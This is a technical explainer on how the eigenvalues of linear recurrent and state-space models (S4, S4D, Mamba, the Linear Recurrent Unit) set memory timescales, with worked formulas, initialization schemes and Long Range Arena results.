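# Reading memory timescales from the eigenvalues of linear recurrent and state-space models

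## How a linear recurrence forgets and how eigenvalues measure it

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence of words, audio samples or pixels one element at a time. It stores what it has read in a state, a vector or matrix of fixed size that it updates at every step. Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, instead keep all earlier elements and compare each new one with all of them, so their computation per step grows with the length of the sequence. A recurrent layer does the same amount of computation at every step, but its fixed-size state cannot hold everything. Older inputs fade from the state, and how fast they fade limits which tasks the layer can do.

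In state-space models such as S4 (2021) and Mamba (2023), and in close relatives such as the Linear Recurrent Unit, the fading is unusually simple. At each step, a layer multiplies the old state by a transition matrix and adds the new input, with nothing nonlinear in between. The matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain directions. A short calculation converts each eigenvalue into the number of steps for which one part of the state lasts. Researchers therefore read the whole set of eigenvalues, the spectrum, as a profile of the layer's memory. This profile is easy to over-read because the spectrum doesn't show how strongly the layer writes to and reads from each part of the state.

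### The recurrence and its place in a network

The layer follows two equations:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

yₜ = C hₜ

Here xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the state, and yₜ is the output. A is the transition matrix, B maps the input into the state, and C maps the state to the output. If A is the same at every step, the layer is a fixed (or "linear time-invariant") recurrence. The formulas below assume this. In Mamba the transition matrix changes with the input, so products of successive eigenvalues replace the powers of a single eigenvalue. *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (2025) proves this for diagonal matrices.

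Such a layer is rarely used alone. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, stack six of them, with a nonlinear block after each. The recurrence moves information through time, and the nonlinear blocks transform it separately at each position. Orvieto and colleagues argue that this alternation is enough to approximate highly nonlinear systems. Amo Alonso, Sieber and Zeilinger (2024), in *State Space Models as Foundation Models*, call the operations around the recurrence its scaffolding. They admit that nobody understands the scaffolding's design well and that people tend to pick whatever performs best. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement, often used in reinforcement learning, in which a nonlinear encoder feeds a fixed linear recurrence.

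In a deep layer, the input xₜ is whatever the layers below computed at position t, possibly from many earlier words. An eigenvalue therefore measures how long one layer keeps its own input, which is narrower than how long the model remembers a word.

To see the fading, start from an empty state and write out a few steps. The state is Bx₁ after one step, then ABx₁ + Bx₂, then A²Bx₁ + ABx₂ + Bx₃. An input from k steps ago has gone through k multiplications by A:

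hₜ = Σₖ Aᵏ B xₜ₋ₖ

Now feed the layer a single pulse of size 1 and zeros ever after. The output k steps later is

Kₖ = C Aᵏ B

This sequence of numbers is the kernel, or impulse response. Because the layer is linear, its output for any other input is a sum of shifted and scaled copies of the kernel. So the kernel completely describes the layer's input-output behavior, and what the layer forgets depends on the powers of A.

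### From matrix powers to modes

Powers of a matrix are hard to read, and powers of a number are easy. Diagonalization gets from one to the other. Write A = PΛP⁻¹, where the columns of P are the eigenvectors of A and Λ is a diagonal matrix with the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. In the product A·A the inner P⁻¹P cancels, which leaves PΛ²P⁻¹, and in general Aᵏ = PΛᵏP⁻¹. Put this into the kernel, define b = P⁻¹B and c = CP, and it becomes

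Kₖ = Σⱼ cⱼ bⱼ λⱼᵏ

Each term is one mode, a component of the state that is multiplied by a single eigenvalue at each step, independently of the other modes. bⱼ is the mode's input weight and cⱼ is its output weight.

This applies to almost every matrix, because almost every matrix diagonalizes if one allows complex numbers, a classical result that Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022) recall in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*. Many newer layers make A diagonal from the start. An exception arises when two layers, each with a single mode of 0.99, are stacked with nothing nonlinear between them. The pair has the kernel (k + 1)·0.99ᵏ, which climbs for about 98 steps to 37 times its first value before it falls. Both eigenvalues are 0.99, but no sum of pure decays at 0.99 could produce that rise. Something similar can happen inside one diagonalizable layer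 if its eigenvectors are far from orthogonal, which matters for delay lines and delta-rule layers.

### Timescale and half-life

After k steps a mode has shrunk to |λ|ᵏ of its original size. Its timescale τ is the number of steps after which 1/e of it remains, about 37%. Solving |λ|^τ = 1/e gives

τ = −1 / ln|λ|

The half-life is ln 2 times that, or about 0.69 τ.

| Eigenvalue | Timescale (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Left after 100 steps | Left after 1,000 steps |
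|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 6.6 | 0.003% | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 69.0 | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 692.8 | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The pattern in the timescale column follows from τ ≈ 1/(1 − |λ|) − ½, an approximation that is good when |λ| is near 1. Reducing the gap between |λ| and 1 to a tenth of its size makes the memory last about ten times as long. A histogram of raw eigenvalues between 0 and 1 therefore shows memory poorly, because 0.99 and 0.999 fall into the same bar. A logarithmic axis of timescales separates them. Rounding to three decimals is also misleading, because an eigenvalue of 0.9996, which has a timescale of about 2,500 steps, appears as 1.000, which would mean a mode that never fades. If the magnitude is above 1, the mode grows without limit, so designers usually force the magnitudes to stay below 1.

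The 1/e mark is a convention. If the next layer can still use a signal at 1% of its initial strength, a mode stays useful for 4.6 timescales, but if the layer needs half the initial strength, the mode stays useful for only 0.69. Amo Alonso and colleagues give an informal rule that a system has long-range memory if all its eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle and very close to it. This is stricter than the kernel formula requires, since one slow mode with non-negligible weight is enough.

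### Complex eigenvalues: modes that turn

A real matrix can have complex eigenvalues, and a mode with a complex eigenvalue rotates as it decays. If λ = r·exp(iθ), then λᵏ = rᵏ·exp(iθk). The magnitude r sets the timescale as before, and the phase θ is the angle the mode rotates per step.

The eigenvalue λ = 0.99·exp(iπ/10) rotates its mode by 18 degrees per step, so the mode completes a turn every 20 steps and shrinks to 82% of its size with each turn. Its timescale is 99.5 steps, the same as for the real eigenvalue 0.99, and it makes about five turns in that time.

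Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in conjugate pairs, and the imaginary parts of each pair cancel in the output, leaving a decaying cosine. With suitable weights, the cosine starts at its peak, passes through zero at step 5, reaches −90% of the peak at step 10 and is back at +82% at step 20. At step 5 the state still holds 95% of the pulse, but at a right angle to the direction this output reads, so the zero does not mean the pulse has been forgotten. A different output weight would pick it up.

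The timescale formula uses the eigenvalue's magnitude. Applying it to the real part alone, which is 0.94 for this eigenvalue, would give 17 steps instead of 99.5.

An eigenvalue's phase affects which input frequencies its mode is sensitive to. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025), which analyzes recurrent networks in control-theory terms, explains that a real eigenvalue near +1 gives slow decay over a broad frequency band, while a complex pair near the unit circle gives an oscillating memory for a narrow band. The example mode responds most to inputs that repeat every 20 steps.

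### Continuous time and the step size

S4 and Mamba start from a differential equation and turn it into steps afterwards. For one mode the equation is dh/dt = a·h + b·x, with a = −α + iω and α positive. With no input, h shrinks as exp(−αt) and turns at rate ω. To get a recurrence over tokens, choose a step size Δ, the distance that the continuous clock advances at each token, and treat the input as constant during the step. Solving the equation over one step gives

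hₜ = exp(Δa)·hₜ₋₁ + [(exp(Δa) − 1)/a]·b·xₜ

This method is called zero-order hold. The recurrence has eigenvalue λ = exp(Δa), with phase Δω and a timescale of 1/(Δα) steps.

λ depends on Δ and a only through their product. A decay rate of 0.5 with a step size of 0.01 gives 200 steps, and so does a decay rate of 5 with a step size of 0.001. Someone who finds −0.5 in every entry of such a layer's continuous matrix therefore still needs Δ to work out its memory in tokens. Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2022) note in *How to Train Your HiPPO* that, for all the standard discretization methods, the discretized system depends on A, B and Δ only through ΔA and ΔB, so one can equally think of Δ as stretching the layer's memory.

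One definition of a layer's timescale is the average age of an input under the weighting exp(−t). This gives 1/Δ as the length of the dependencies the layer captures, so S4's usual starting range for Δ, from 0.001 to 0.1, corresponds to lengths from 1,000 steps down to 10. By the 1/e definition, a mode with decay rate 0.5, the standard starting value in the diagonal variants of S4, lasts 2/Δ, or 2,000 steps down to 20. The results differ by a factor of two because exp(−t) is the square of such a mode's envelope, exp(−t/2). Papers that report "timescales" are therefore not always reporting the same quantity.

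The step size Δ also affects the phase. Doubling Δ makes the mode fade in half as many steps and rotate twice as far in each. Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models*, regard this coupling as a defect because adjusting decay through Δ also changes the frequencies. They add that once Δω passes π, the phase wraps around and a fast rotation becomes indistinguishable from a slower one.

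The formula λ = exp(Δa) comes from the zero-order hold. The original S4 used the bilinear method, where λ = (1 + Δa/2)/(1 − Δa/2). The two methods agree almost perfectly for modes that barely rotate, but they diverge as rotation gets faster. With a = −0.5 + 20i and Δ = 0.1, the zero-order hold gives a timescale of 20 steps and the bilinear method gives 40. Gu, Gupta and colleagues found no noticeable difference in accuracy between the two methods, so the choice matters mostly when reading timescales from the eigenvalues.

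### How long a mode lasts and how much it contributes

So far every formula has concerned λ. The kernel also contains the weights cⱼbⱼ, and these can make a slow mode dominant or irrelevant.

Suppose a layer has two modes. One has eigenvalue 0.9 and weight 1, the other eigenvalue 0.999 and weight 0.001:

Kₖ = 0.9ᵏ + 0.001·0.999ᵏ

The slow mode supplies only a thousandth of the initial response, although the spectrum alone would suggest a memory of a thousand steps. It catches up with the fast mode when (0.999/0.9)ᵏ = 1,000, so k = ln 1,000 / ln 1.11, or about 66 steps. By then each mode has fallen just below 0.1% of the initial peak, and their sum is 0.19% of it. The slow mode soon becomes nearly the whole response and remains so for hundreds of steps, but at a level that may well have little effect on the next layer.

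Even with the eigenvalues and weights fixed, how much the long memory matters depends on the input. With a constant input of 1, the fast mode settles at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the slow mode at 0.001/(1 − 0.999) = 1, so the slow mode supplies 9% of the output. With random noise as input, the slow mode by itself accounts for only about 0.01% of the output's variance.

A mode's input and output weights affect the output only through their product. Multiplying the input weight by 10 and dividing the output weight by 10 makes the mode's state ten times larger but leaves the kernel unchanged. A list of timescales is therefore much more useful with |cⱼbⱼ| beside each entry. In DSS, an early diagonal model, the product of the two weights was trained directly.

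*Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025) finds that the eigenvalues of A alone determine which past inputs the state holds. Changing a nonzero input weight only rescales one coordinate of the state, and freely chosen output weights could undo the rescaling, so the state holds the same information either way. Whether the trained layer passes that information on still depends on b and c.

The weights also determine when a layer responds. For example, a layer might have 20 modes of magnitude 0.99, with phases spaced 18 degrees apart around the circle and a weight of 1/20 each. Every mode has a timescale of 99.5 steps. After a pulse, the layer responds immediately, outputs zero for 19 steps because the modes' contributions cancel exactly, and responds again at step 20 with 82% of the original strength, so the response does not decay smoothly. Solozabal and colleagues propose evenly spaced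 phases like these as a starting point for training. Without the decay, the modes form a discrete Fourier transform and can represent any circular kernel whose length equals the number of modes.

Sums of modes can also imitate slow forgetting. Many natural signals have correlations that fall off as a power of the elapsed time, which is eventually far slower than any single exponential. In *The Cost of Long Memory*, Song (2026) calculates how many modes a linear recurrence needs to forecast a process whose best predictor has power-law memory. The number grows with the square of log(1/error), and Song proves that no linear state can do better. Doubling the number of correct digits therefore takes about four times as many modes. This growth is fairly modest, so a layer made entirely of exponentials need not look exponential over the time range of interest.

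### Why slow modes grow large

A mode that fades slowly adds up more of the past, and its values grow accordingly. Take one mode with input weight 1, so that hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + xₜ, and feed it white noise: independent random inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. The state is the sum of λᵏxₜ₋ₖ over all past steps. When one squares this sum and averages, the products of different inputs vanish and only the squares survive:

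E|hₜ|² = Σₖ |λ|²ᵏ = 1/(1 − |λ|²)

For eigenvalues of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, the variance of the state is 5.3, 50 and 500. Near 1, the variance is about half the timescale. The typical size of the state is the square root of the variance, so identical inputs produce values around 22 in a mode at 0.999 and around 2.3 in a mode at 0.9. Large activations in a slow mode result from accumulation and are not evidence that the mode is important.

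Real inputs are rarely white noise. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, extend the formula to inputs that are positively correlated over time, which make the state larger still. If the correlation between inputs is multiplied by 0.9 with each additional step between them, their formula gives a variance of about 870 for a mode at 0.99, seventeen times the white-noise value. Phase also affects the state's size when inputs are correlated, although it does not affect the white-noise variance. Under a constant input of 1, a real mode at 0.99 climbs to 100, while the rotating mode 0.99·exp(iπ/10) settles at a magnitude of 3.2 because contributions from different moments point in different directions and mostly cancel.

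Orvieto and colleagues ran into this growth when they moved the initial eigenvalues closer to the unit circle and the loss at the start of training rose sharply. To correct it, they multiplied each mode's input by √(1 − |λ|²) at initialization, which gives every mode the same white-noise variance. The factor is 0.44 for |λ| = 0.9 and 0.045 for |λ| = 0.999, so with this initialization a single pulse leaves a trace in the slow mode about a tenth as large as in the fast mode. Discretization has a similar effect, since a small Δ shrinks the input as well as slowing the decay.

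Slow modes are also more sensitive to small changes in λ. Zucchet and Orvieto calculate that, under white noise, the mean square of the state's sensitivity to λ is (1 + λ²)/(1 − λ²)³, which is 264 at λ = 0.9 and about 250,000 at λ = 0.99. Long memories are therefore hard to learn even when the network's dynamics stay stable.

### Where the method comes from

Engineers were using this algebra to describe filters, circuits and machines as sums of decaying modes before it was applied to neural networks. Linear systems theory calls the eigenvalues poles and the weights on the modes residues. *Modeling nonuniform energy decay through the modal decomposition of acoustic radiance transfer* (2024) uses the same sum of residues times powers of poles to model how sound dies away in a room.

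In neural networks, the idea came from studying why training failed. A recurrent network learns from an error signal that travels backwards through the steps the state took forwards. *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* (Hochreiter), which builds on a 1991 thesis, showed that each step back multiplies this signal by another factor, and that factors below 1 make it vanish exponentially. In the experiments it reports, conventional methods already had trouble when the relevant input was more than 10 steps back. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) explicitly linked this to eigenvalues. In a linear network, the backward factors multiply to a power of the transition matrix, so the long-range part of the gradient vanishes if the largest eigenvalue is below 1 in magnitude. That eigenvalue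 therefore limits both how long the state keeps an input and how far back the error signal can reach during training.

In the nonlinear networks of that period, the eigenvalues gave only a bound on the timescale. Each step also multiplied the signal by the slope of the activation function, which varied with the input and, for the logistic sigmoid, never exceeded ¼. A sigmoid network could therefore have a largest eigenvalue of 3 and still lose its gradients. A linear recurrence has no activation function, so its eigenvalues give the timescale of each mode exactly.

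## S4 and the Linear Recurrent Unit: fixed eigenvalues on long-sequence tasks

Each eigenvalue gives a timescale exactly, so a designer can choose before training how long a layer retains information. S4, its diagonal version S4D and the Linear Recurrent Unit are fixed recurrences that rely on this, and much of their success on long sequences depends on their initial eigenvalues.

### Starting eigenvalues in S4 and S4D

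S4 takes its starting matrix from HiPPO (2020), a theory of how to compress a signal's past into a fixed number of values. Under HiPPO, the state holds the coefficients of the polynomial that best approximates the input so far. S4 rewrites the HiPPO matrix as a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank correction and trains it in that form. A later model, DSS, keeps only the diagonal part and recovers most of S4's performance.

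For S4D, Gu and colleagues offer three diagonal starting points. S4D-LegS keeps the diagonal part of the rewritten HiPPO matrix. The other two are formulas for the continuous-time eigenvalues:

S4D-Inv: aₙ = −½ + i·(N/π)·(N/(2n + 1) − 1)

S4D-Lin: aₙ = −½ + iπn

Here N is the state size and n counts the modes from 0. S4D-Inv closely approximates S4D-LegS, in which a few modes rotate very fast and most rotate slowly. For N = 64, the first two frequencies of S4D-Inv are 1,283 and 414, and the 32nd is 0.3. Orvieto and colleagues print n + 1 where the formula above has 2n + 1, so comparing spectra across codebases requires checking which version each one uses. S4D-Lin spaces its frequencies evenly, like those of a Fourier series.

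S4D runs a separate small recurrence for each input channel, each with its own step size Δ. In S4D-Lin every mode has decay rate ½, so all modes of a channel share the timescale 2/Δ worked out earlier. This timescale ranges from 2,000 steps at Δ = 0.001 (|λ| = 0.9995) to 20 steps at Δ = 0.1 (|λ| = 0.951). The modes differ only in frequency. Mode n rotates by πΔn per step and completes a turn every 2/(Δn) steps, so it makes n turns per timescale for any Δ.

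The layer's timescales vary because Δ varies across channels. Implementations usually draw the logarithm of Δ uniformly, which gives about as many channels with timescales between 20 and 200 steps as between 200 and 2,000. In the fastest channels, some modes have the same frequency. At Δ = 0.1, mode 10 turns by half a circle per step and mode 20 by a full circle, which looks the same as not turning. The 32 modes have only 11 distinct frequencies.

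Modes with a real part of zero would never fade. *Autocorrelation Matters* (2024) tests this choice and warns that some real parts can end up non-negative after training unless the model's parameterization prevents it. A positive real part would put the magnitude above 1.

### The Linear Recurrent Unit

To find out which parts of S4 mattered, Orvieto and colleagues put an ordinary recurrent network into S4's six-layer architecture and changed one thing at a time. They measured accuracy on Long Range Arena, a benchmark of six classification tasks. In sCIFAR, the model classifies an image from a sequence of pixels. The inputs are nested operations on lists of digits in ListOps, reviews read byte by byte in Text, and pairs of documents in Retrieval. In Pathfinder and the much longer PathX, the model reads a drawing pixel by pixel and decides whether a path connects two points. Each result is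 an average over three runs.

Removing the tanh from the recurrence raised accuracy from 69.9% to 72.2% on sCIFAR and from 43.9% to 50.4% on ListOps, but Pathfinder stayed at chance. The eigenvalues at initialization may explain the Pathfinder result. The network used Glorot initialization, which fills the matrix with independent Gaussian numbers of variance 1/N. For large N, the eigenvalues of such a matrix are spread evenly over the unit disk, so few are very close to the edge. Half have magnitudes below 0.71, which means timescales under three steps. About 2% exceed 0.99 and 0.2% exceed 0.999. With 256 modes, one would expect about five to last 100 steps and at most one to last 1,000, while a Pathfinder drawing is a sequence of 1,024 pixels.

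Next, Orvieto and colleagues made the matrix diagonal and trained its complex eigenvalues directly. Storing each eigenvalue as a real and an imaginary part raised sCIFAR accuracy to 86.5% but left Pathfinder at chance. They then wrote λ = exp(−ν + iθ), so that ν controls the decay and θ the rotation. They argue that this suits the Adam optimizer, which scales each parameter's steps separately. Pathfinder accuracy rose to 65.4%, with a standard error of 9.0 points, so results must have varied widely across the three runs.

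The next change guaranteed stability:

λ = exp(−exp(ν′) + iθ)

The inner exponential is always positive, so the magnitude stays below 1 whatever value ν′ takes during training. Since ln|λ| = −exp(ν′), the timescale is exp(−ν′), and the trained parameter ν′ is minus the logarithm of the timescale. Adding a fixed amount to ν′ therefore changes the timescale by the same percentage whether it is 10 steps or 10,000. Accuracy on Pathfinder rose to 93.5%, and the standard error fell to 0.5.

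Finally, they initialized the eigenvalues on a ring near the unit circle. They drew |λ|² uniformly between r_min² and r_max² and the phase uniformly from the whole circle, which covers the ring evenly. With magnitudes from 0.9 to 0.999, accuracy on Pathfinder reached 94.4%. The ring added 0.9 points, while enforcing stability had added 28, so most of the gain came from letting the optimizer move slow modes safely rather than from starting with more of them.

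A sweep on sCIFAR shows how the two interact. In these runs r_min was 0.9.

| r_max | Longest starting timescale (steps) | No stability | With stability | With stability and normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 87.9% | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 81.9% | 88.1% | 89.0% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 84.8% | 87.5% | 89.0% |

Without stability, longer starting memories lowered accuracy. With stability alone, starting at 100 steps worked better than starting at 1,000. The 1,000-step ring caused no loss of accuracy only with the input normalization described earlier, whose factors are trained with the rest of the network. In the top row, every mode starts with a timescale of 9.5 steps, less than a third of one 32-pixel image row, yet accuracy is only 0.7 points below the best. Training may have lengthened those memories, but sCIFAR doesn't seem to require long memories at the start.

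*Revisiting Glorot Initialization for Long-Range Linear Recurrences* (Bar, Seleznova and colleagues, 2025) disputes this starting point, because eigenvalues fill the unit disk evenly only in the limit of infinitely large matrices. In a finite matrix, the largest eigenvalue tends to sit slightly outside the unit circle, by an amount of order 1/√N. For a real matrix with N = 500, the paper's formula gives an expected largest magnitude of about 1.016. Over 1,000 steps, an eigenvalue of that magnitude makes its component of the state grow by a factor of about 8 million. The paper proposes shrinking the whole matrix slightly, so that the largest eigenvalue falls inside the circle with a probability of about 86%.

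In Bar and colleagues' experiments, unmodified Glorot matrices failed to train on sCIFAR, ListOps and a movie-review task, while the rescaled dense version reached 81.5% on sCIFAR. Orvieto and colleagues had trained unmodified matrices to 72.2% on the same task, so the failure evidently depends on details of the setup. Bar and colleagues also tested a baseline with half the variance, which shrinks the disk to a radius of about 0.71, so even the longest mode starts with a timescale of about three steps. More surprisingly, this baseline still reached 88.7% on reviews of up to 8,000 tokens, slightly more than the rescaled version's 87.6%.

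The rings that Orvieto and colleagues chose for the final Linear Recurrent Unit fit this pattern. The last column gives their reproduction of S4D.

| Task | Starting magnitudes | Starting timescales (steps) | Linear Recurrent Unit | S4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.4 to 9.5 | 89.4% | 86.4% |
| Retrieval | 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.4 to 9.5 | 89.9% | 89.5% |
| ListOps | 0 to 0.99 | up to 99.5 | 60.2% | 60.2% |
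| sCIFAR | 0.9 to 0.999 | 9.5 to 1,000 | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| Pathfinder | 0.9 to 0.999 | 9.5 to 1,000 | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| PathX | 0.999 to 0.9999 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 94.2% | 97.5% |

The Text task has long sequences, but its best ring has the shortest memory in the table. Presumably the model can classify a review from a few telling phrases without connecting distant ones. Sequence length is therefore a poor guide to the timescales a task requires. The rings are tuned starting values, though, and the trained spectra could look different.

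### PathX: long timescales that were not enough

PathX images have about 16,000 pixels, in rows of 128, so even two vertically adjacent pixels are 128 steps apart. Orvieto and colleagues initialized the eigenvalues between 0.999 and 0.9999. This gave the layer timescales suited to the task, but it needed two further changes to work.

Without normalization, the loss started high and soon settled at a poor value, with accuracy at chance on both training and test data. Their formula for an evenly covered ring shows the size of the problem. Under white noise, the state's mean squared size, relative to that of the projected input, settles at

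ln[(1 − r_min²)/(1 − r_max²)] / (r_max² − r_min²)

This is about 4 for a full disk of radius 0.99 and about 1,280 for the PathX ring. With normalization, training accuracy rose, but test accuracy stayed at chance. When Orvieto and colleagues also restricted the starting phases from the whole circle to between 0 and π/10, test accuracy reached 94.2%. Of the four combinations of normalization and phase restriction, all with slow modes, only the one using both solved the task.

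The phases matter because they determine which inputs accumulate in a slow mode. When phases cover the whole circle, nine modes in ten complete a turn in under 20 steps, and steady input mostly cancels in a rotating mode. At a magnitude of 0.9999, a constant input of 1 brings a real mode to 10,000 but a mode that turns by 90 degrees per step only to about 0.7. Over its timescale of 10,000 steps, the rotating mode retains fine, rapidly alternating patterns but almost nothing about slow structure. Orvieto and colleagues argue that initializing the phases across the whole circle biases the network toward spurious local patterns, and that training does not recover from this.

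S4D has a version of each remedy, since a small Δ shrinks both the input and the rotation. At Δ = 0.001 and N = 128, S4D-Lin starts with magnitudes of 0.9995 and phases between 0 and π/8. When Orvieto and colleagues replaced S4D's exact input multiplier with plain Δ, accuracy hardly changed. Even so, S4D-Lin stayed at chance on PathX in Gu and colleagues' original experiments, while S4D-Inv and S4D-LegS, which have practically the same decay rates but different frequencies, scored above chance. S4D-Lin reached 92.6% in a later study that drew Δ from 0.0001 to 0.01, so the failure wasn't inherent in the formula.

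These results are strong evidence that long timescales are not sufficient. The case that they are necessary rests more on arithmetic. A mode with an eigenvalue of magnitude 0.99 keeps about 10⁻⁷⁰ of a pulse after 16,000 steps, and stacking six such modes with nothing nonlinear between them raises this only to about 10⁻⁵¹. Nonlinear blocks could refresh the signal between layers, but six layers that each carry it a few hundred steps would still fall well short of 16,000. A network might also solve PathX without carrying a signal across the whole drawing. The required timescale would then be shorter than the sequence, but still long enough to span several rows.

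### How far training moves the eigenvalues

*Memory Determines Learning Direction* examines how training changes these initial spectra using the memory function, which measures how well a linear readout of the current state can reconstruct the input from k steps ago when the inputs are random and independent. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means none. The function's sum over all delays cannot exceed the number of modes.

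For a single real mode, the memory function at delay k is (1 − λ²)·λ²ᵏ, which sums to 1 over all delays. At λ = 0.9 it is 0.19 for the current input and about 10⁻¹⁰ for the input from 100 steps back. At λ = 0.99 it is 0.02 and 0.003, so the slower mode retains old inputs better and recent inputs less accurately. With several modes, the sum can fall short of the limit if some are near-duplicates, because a second copy adds no information. The study found longer memory functions for S4D-Inv and S4D-Lin than for less structured spectra, and it attributes the difference to the number of usefully distinct modes in each spectrum.

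A layer that starts with short memory might also stay that way. If the correct output depends only on inputs from delays at which the memory function is practically zero, the state series has almost no correlation with the target, so the gradient for the readout weights contains almost no information about it. The derivation holds the eigenvalues fixed, but their gradients can be tiny too. The derivative of the response k steps later with respect to λ is kλᵏ⁻¹, which is around 10⁻⁴³ for λ = 0.9 and k = 1,000.

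The experiments tested S4D on all six Long Range Arena tasks, with 32 modes per recurrence and six random seeds per setting. The eigenvalues were initialized from five spectra: S4D-Inv, S4D-Lin, the eigenvalues of a random matrix, evenly spaced real eigenvalues ("linear"), and complex pairs with evenly spaced magnitudes ("step"). Each model was trained twice, once with trainable eigenvalues and once with frozen ones. The table gives the best of the six runs for two of the spectra.

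| Task | S4D-Inv, trained | S4D-Inv, frozen | Linear, trained | Linear, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 59.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 53.0% |
| Text | 85.3% | 85.7% | 83.9% | 81.5% |
| Retrieval | 86.3% | 90.6% | 89.9% | 89.4% |
| Image (sCIFAR) | 86.4% | 87.3% | 78.2% | 68.6% |
| Pathfinder | 91.0% | 89.9% | 79.7% | 76.9% |
| PathX | 92.2% | 93.2% | 82.0% | 66.9% |

Freezing a good spectrum lowered accuracy by about a point at most and sometimes raised it. Accuracy fell by 15 points on PathX and nearly 10 on images when a poor spectrum was frozen. Training can therefore partly correct a poor initial spectrum, but the resulting models still scored about 10 points below S4D-Inv on PathX. The exception is Retrieval, where the linear spectrum beat trained S4D-Inv.

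In the study's Pathfinder models, eigenvalue magnitudes were almost 1 both before and after training, while the readout weights changed a great deal. The study infers that these models learn mainly through parameters other than the eigenvalues, which agrees with the results of the runs with frozen eigenvalues.

"Almost 1" is too imprecise to describe memory, because a fall in eigenvalue magnitude from 0.9995 to 0.9990 would halve the timescale from 2,000 steps to 1,000. The study's memory functions did lengthen during training, but only modestly. After training, the random, linear and step spectra still gave less memory than the S4D spectra had at the start. Such models also usually give the recurrent parameters a lower learning rate, which limits how far the eigenvalues move. Orvieto and colleagues use a quarter of the base rate on Pathfinder. The finding is best taken as evidence that a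 good starting spectrum needs little adjustment on these tasks, not that timescales stay fixed during training.

### What trained kernels add to the eigenvalues

If much of the learning happens in the readout, the eigenvalues don't reflect it. *Decision S4* (2023), which applies S4 layers to reinforcement learning, therefore plots the trained kernels as well as the powers of each eigenvalue.

*Analysis of Long Range Dependency Understanding in State Space Models* (Ravikumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to analyze the kernels of S4D models that detect security vulnerabilities in source code. The dataset has 22,734 functions from Chromium and the Linux Debian kernel, about a tenth of them vulnerable, and the models received at most 256 tokens of each. Each of the six models had a single feature-extraction stage, which contained an S4D layer in four of them. After training,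 the researchers took the Fourier transform of the S4D kernel to find its dominant frequency. A low-pass kernel, which passes mainly low frequencies, responds to slow trends in the input. A high-pass kernel responds to rapid changes, and a band-pass kernel responds to a range in between.

| Model | Dominant period (tokens) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| S4D alone | 5 to 6 | 87.0 |
| Convolution, then S4D | 7 | 86.2 |
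| Depthwise convolution, then S4D | 12 | 87.2 |
| State memory replay, then S4D | 50 | 88.0 |
| Convolution without S4D | – | 87.7 |

In state memory replay, the model multiplies the convolution's output by the original token embeddings and passes the product to S4D. Ravikumar and colleagues interpret the resulting kernel as low-pass and the depthwise kernel as band-pass. They conclude that S4D alone learned only short-range dependencies, and that replay improved performance by letting it capture long-range ones.

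The first claim, that the same layer learns quite different kernels depending on what precedes it, is well supported. Inferring a kernel's range from its dominant frequency is doubtful, because that frequency mostly reflects the phases of the kernel's strong modes, while its memory depends on their magnitudes. The PathX network with unrestricted phases had modes that lasted up to 10,000 steps but rotated every few steps, so this method would probably have classified its kernels as short-range. Measuring range requires checking how fast the kernel's envelope decays.

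The evidence for a link to performance is also weak. Recall equals accuracy for every model, which indicates that the scores are averages weighted by class size. A classifier that labeled every function safe would get a weighted F1 of about 85.5 on data with these proportions, so all the models score within about three points of a trivial baseline.

*Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, fixes one weakness of the method. A kernel can have a sharp peak at one frequency but most of its energy elsewhere, so the paper classifies kernels by how their energy spreads over the whole frequency range. It applies this to CodeSSM, a 12-layer model whose layers each have one S4D kernel that runs forward through the code and one that runs backward.

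When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned CodeSSM to infer the types of variables, the forward kernel of layer 1 became high-pass and that of layer 4 became band-pass. The model also lost some of its earlier knowledge of code structure, and it does worse than a comparable transformer on this task. Wu and colleagues interpret the change in the kernels as a shift toward short-range dependencies, and they report that versions of the model redesigned to counteract it gained up to 2 F1 points on type inference.

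This is compatible with the Pathfinder result, because fine-tuning can make a kernel high-pass without changing any eigenvalue, by giving more weight to fast-rotating modes. Kernel plots alone can't distinguish this reweighting from a change in the eigenvalues. Comparing each mode's λ and the product cⱼbⱼ before and after training would distinguish them.

### How to space the timescales

In *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences*, Cao (2026) considers which starting spectrum is best for modes that decay without rotating. Cao assumes that each doubling of the distance back into a text adds about the same amount of useful information. Correlations then fall off as a power of distance, and no single timescale is special. A layer should therefore assign the same number of modes to each doubling by spacing its timescales geometrically, from one token up to the length of the context.

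Cao's measure of redundancy makes the same case. For two modes with timescales τ₁ and τ₂, the overlap between their responses is

2√(τ₁τ₂)/(τ₁ + τ₂)

which is 1 for identical modes and depends only on the ratio of the timescales. Timescales of 10 and 100 steps overlap by 0.57, and so do 100 and 1,000. Timescales of 1,000 and 1,010 overlap by 0.99999, so the second of these modes is almost wasted. Random draws produce such near-duplicates and also leave gaps. Evenly spaced decay rates avoid duplicates but put too few modes at the slow end.

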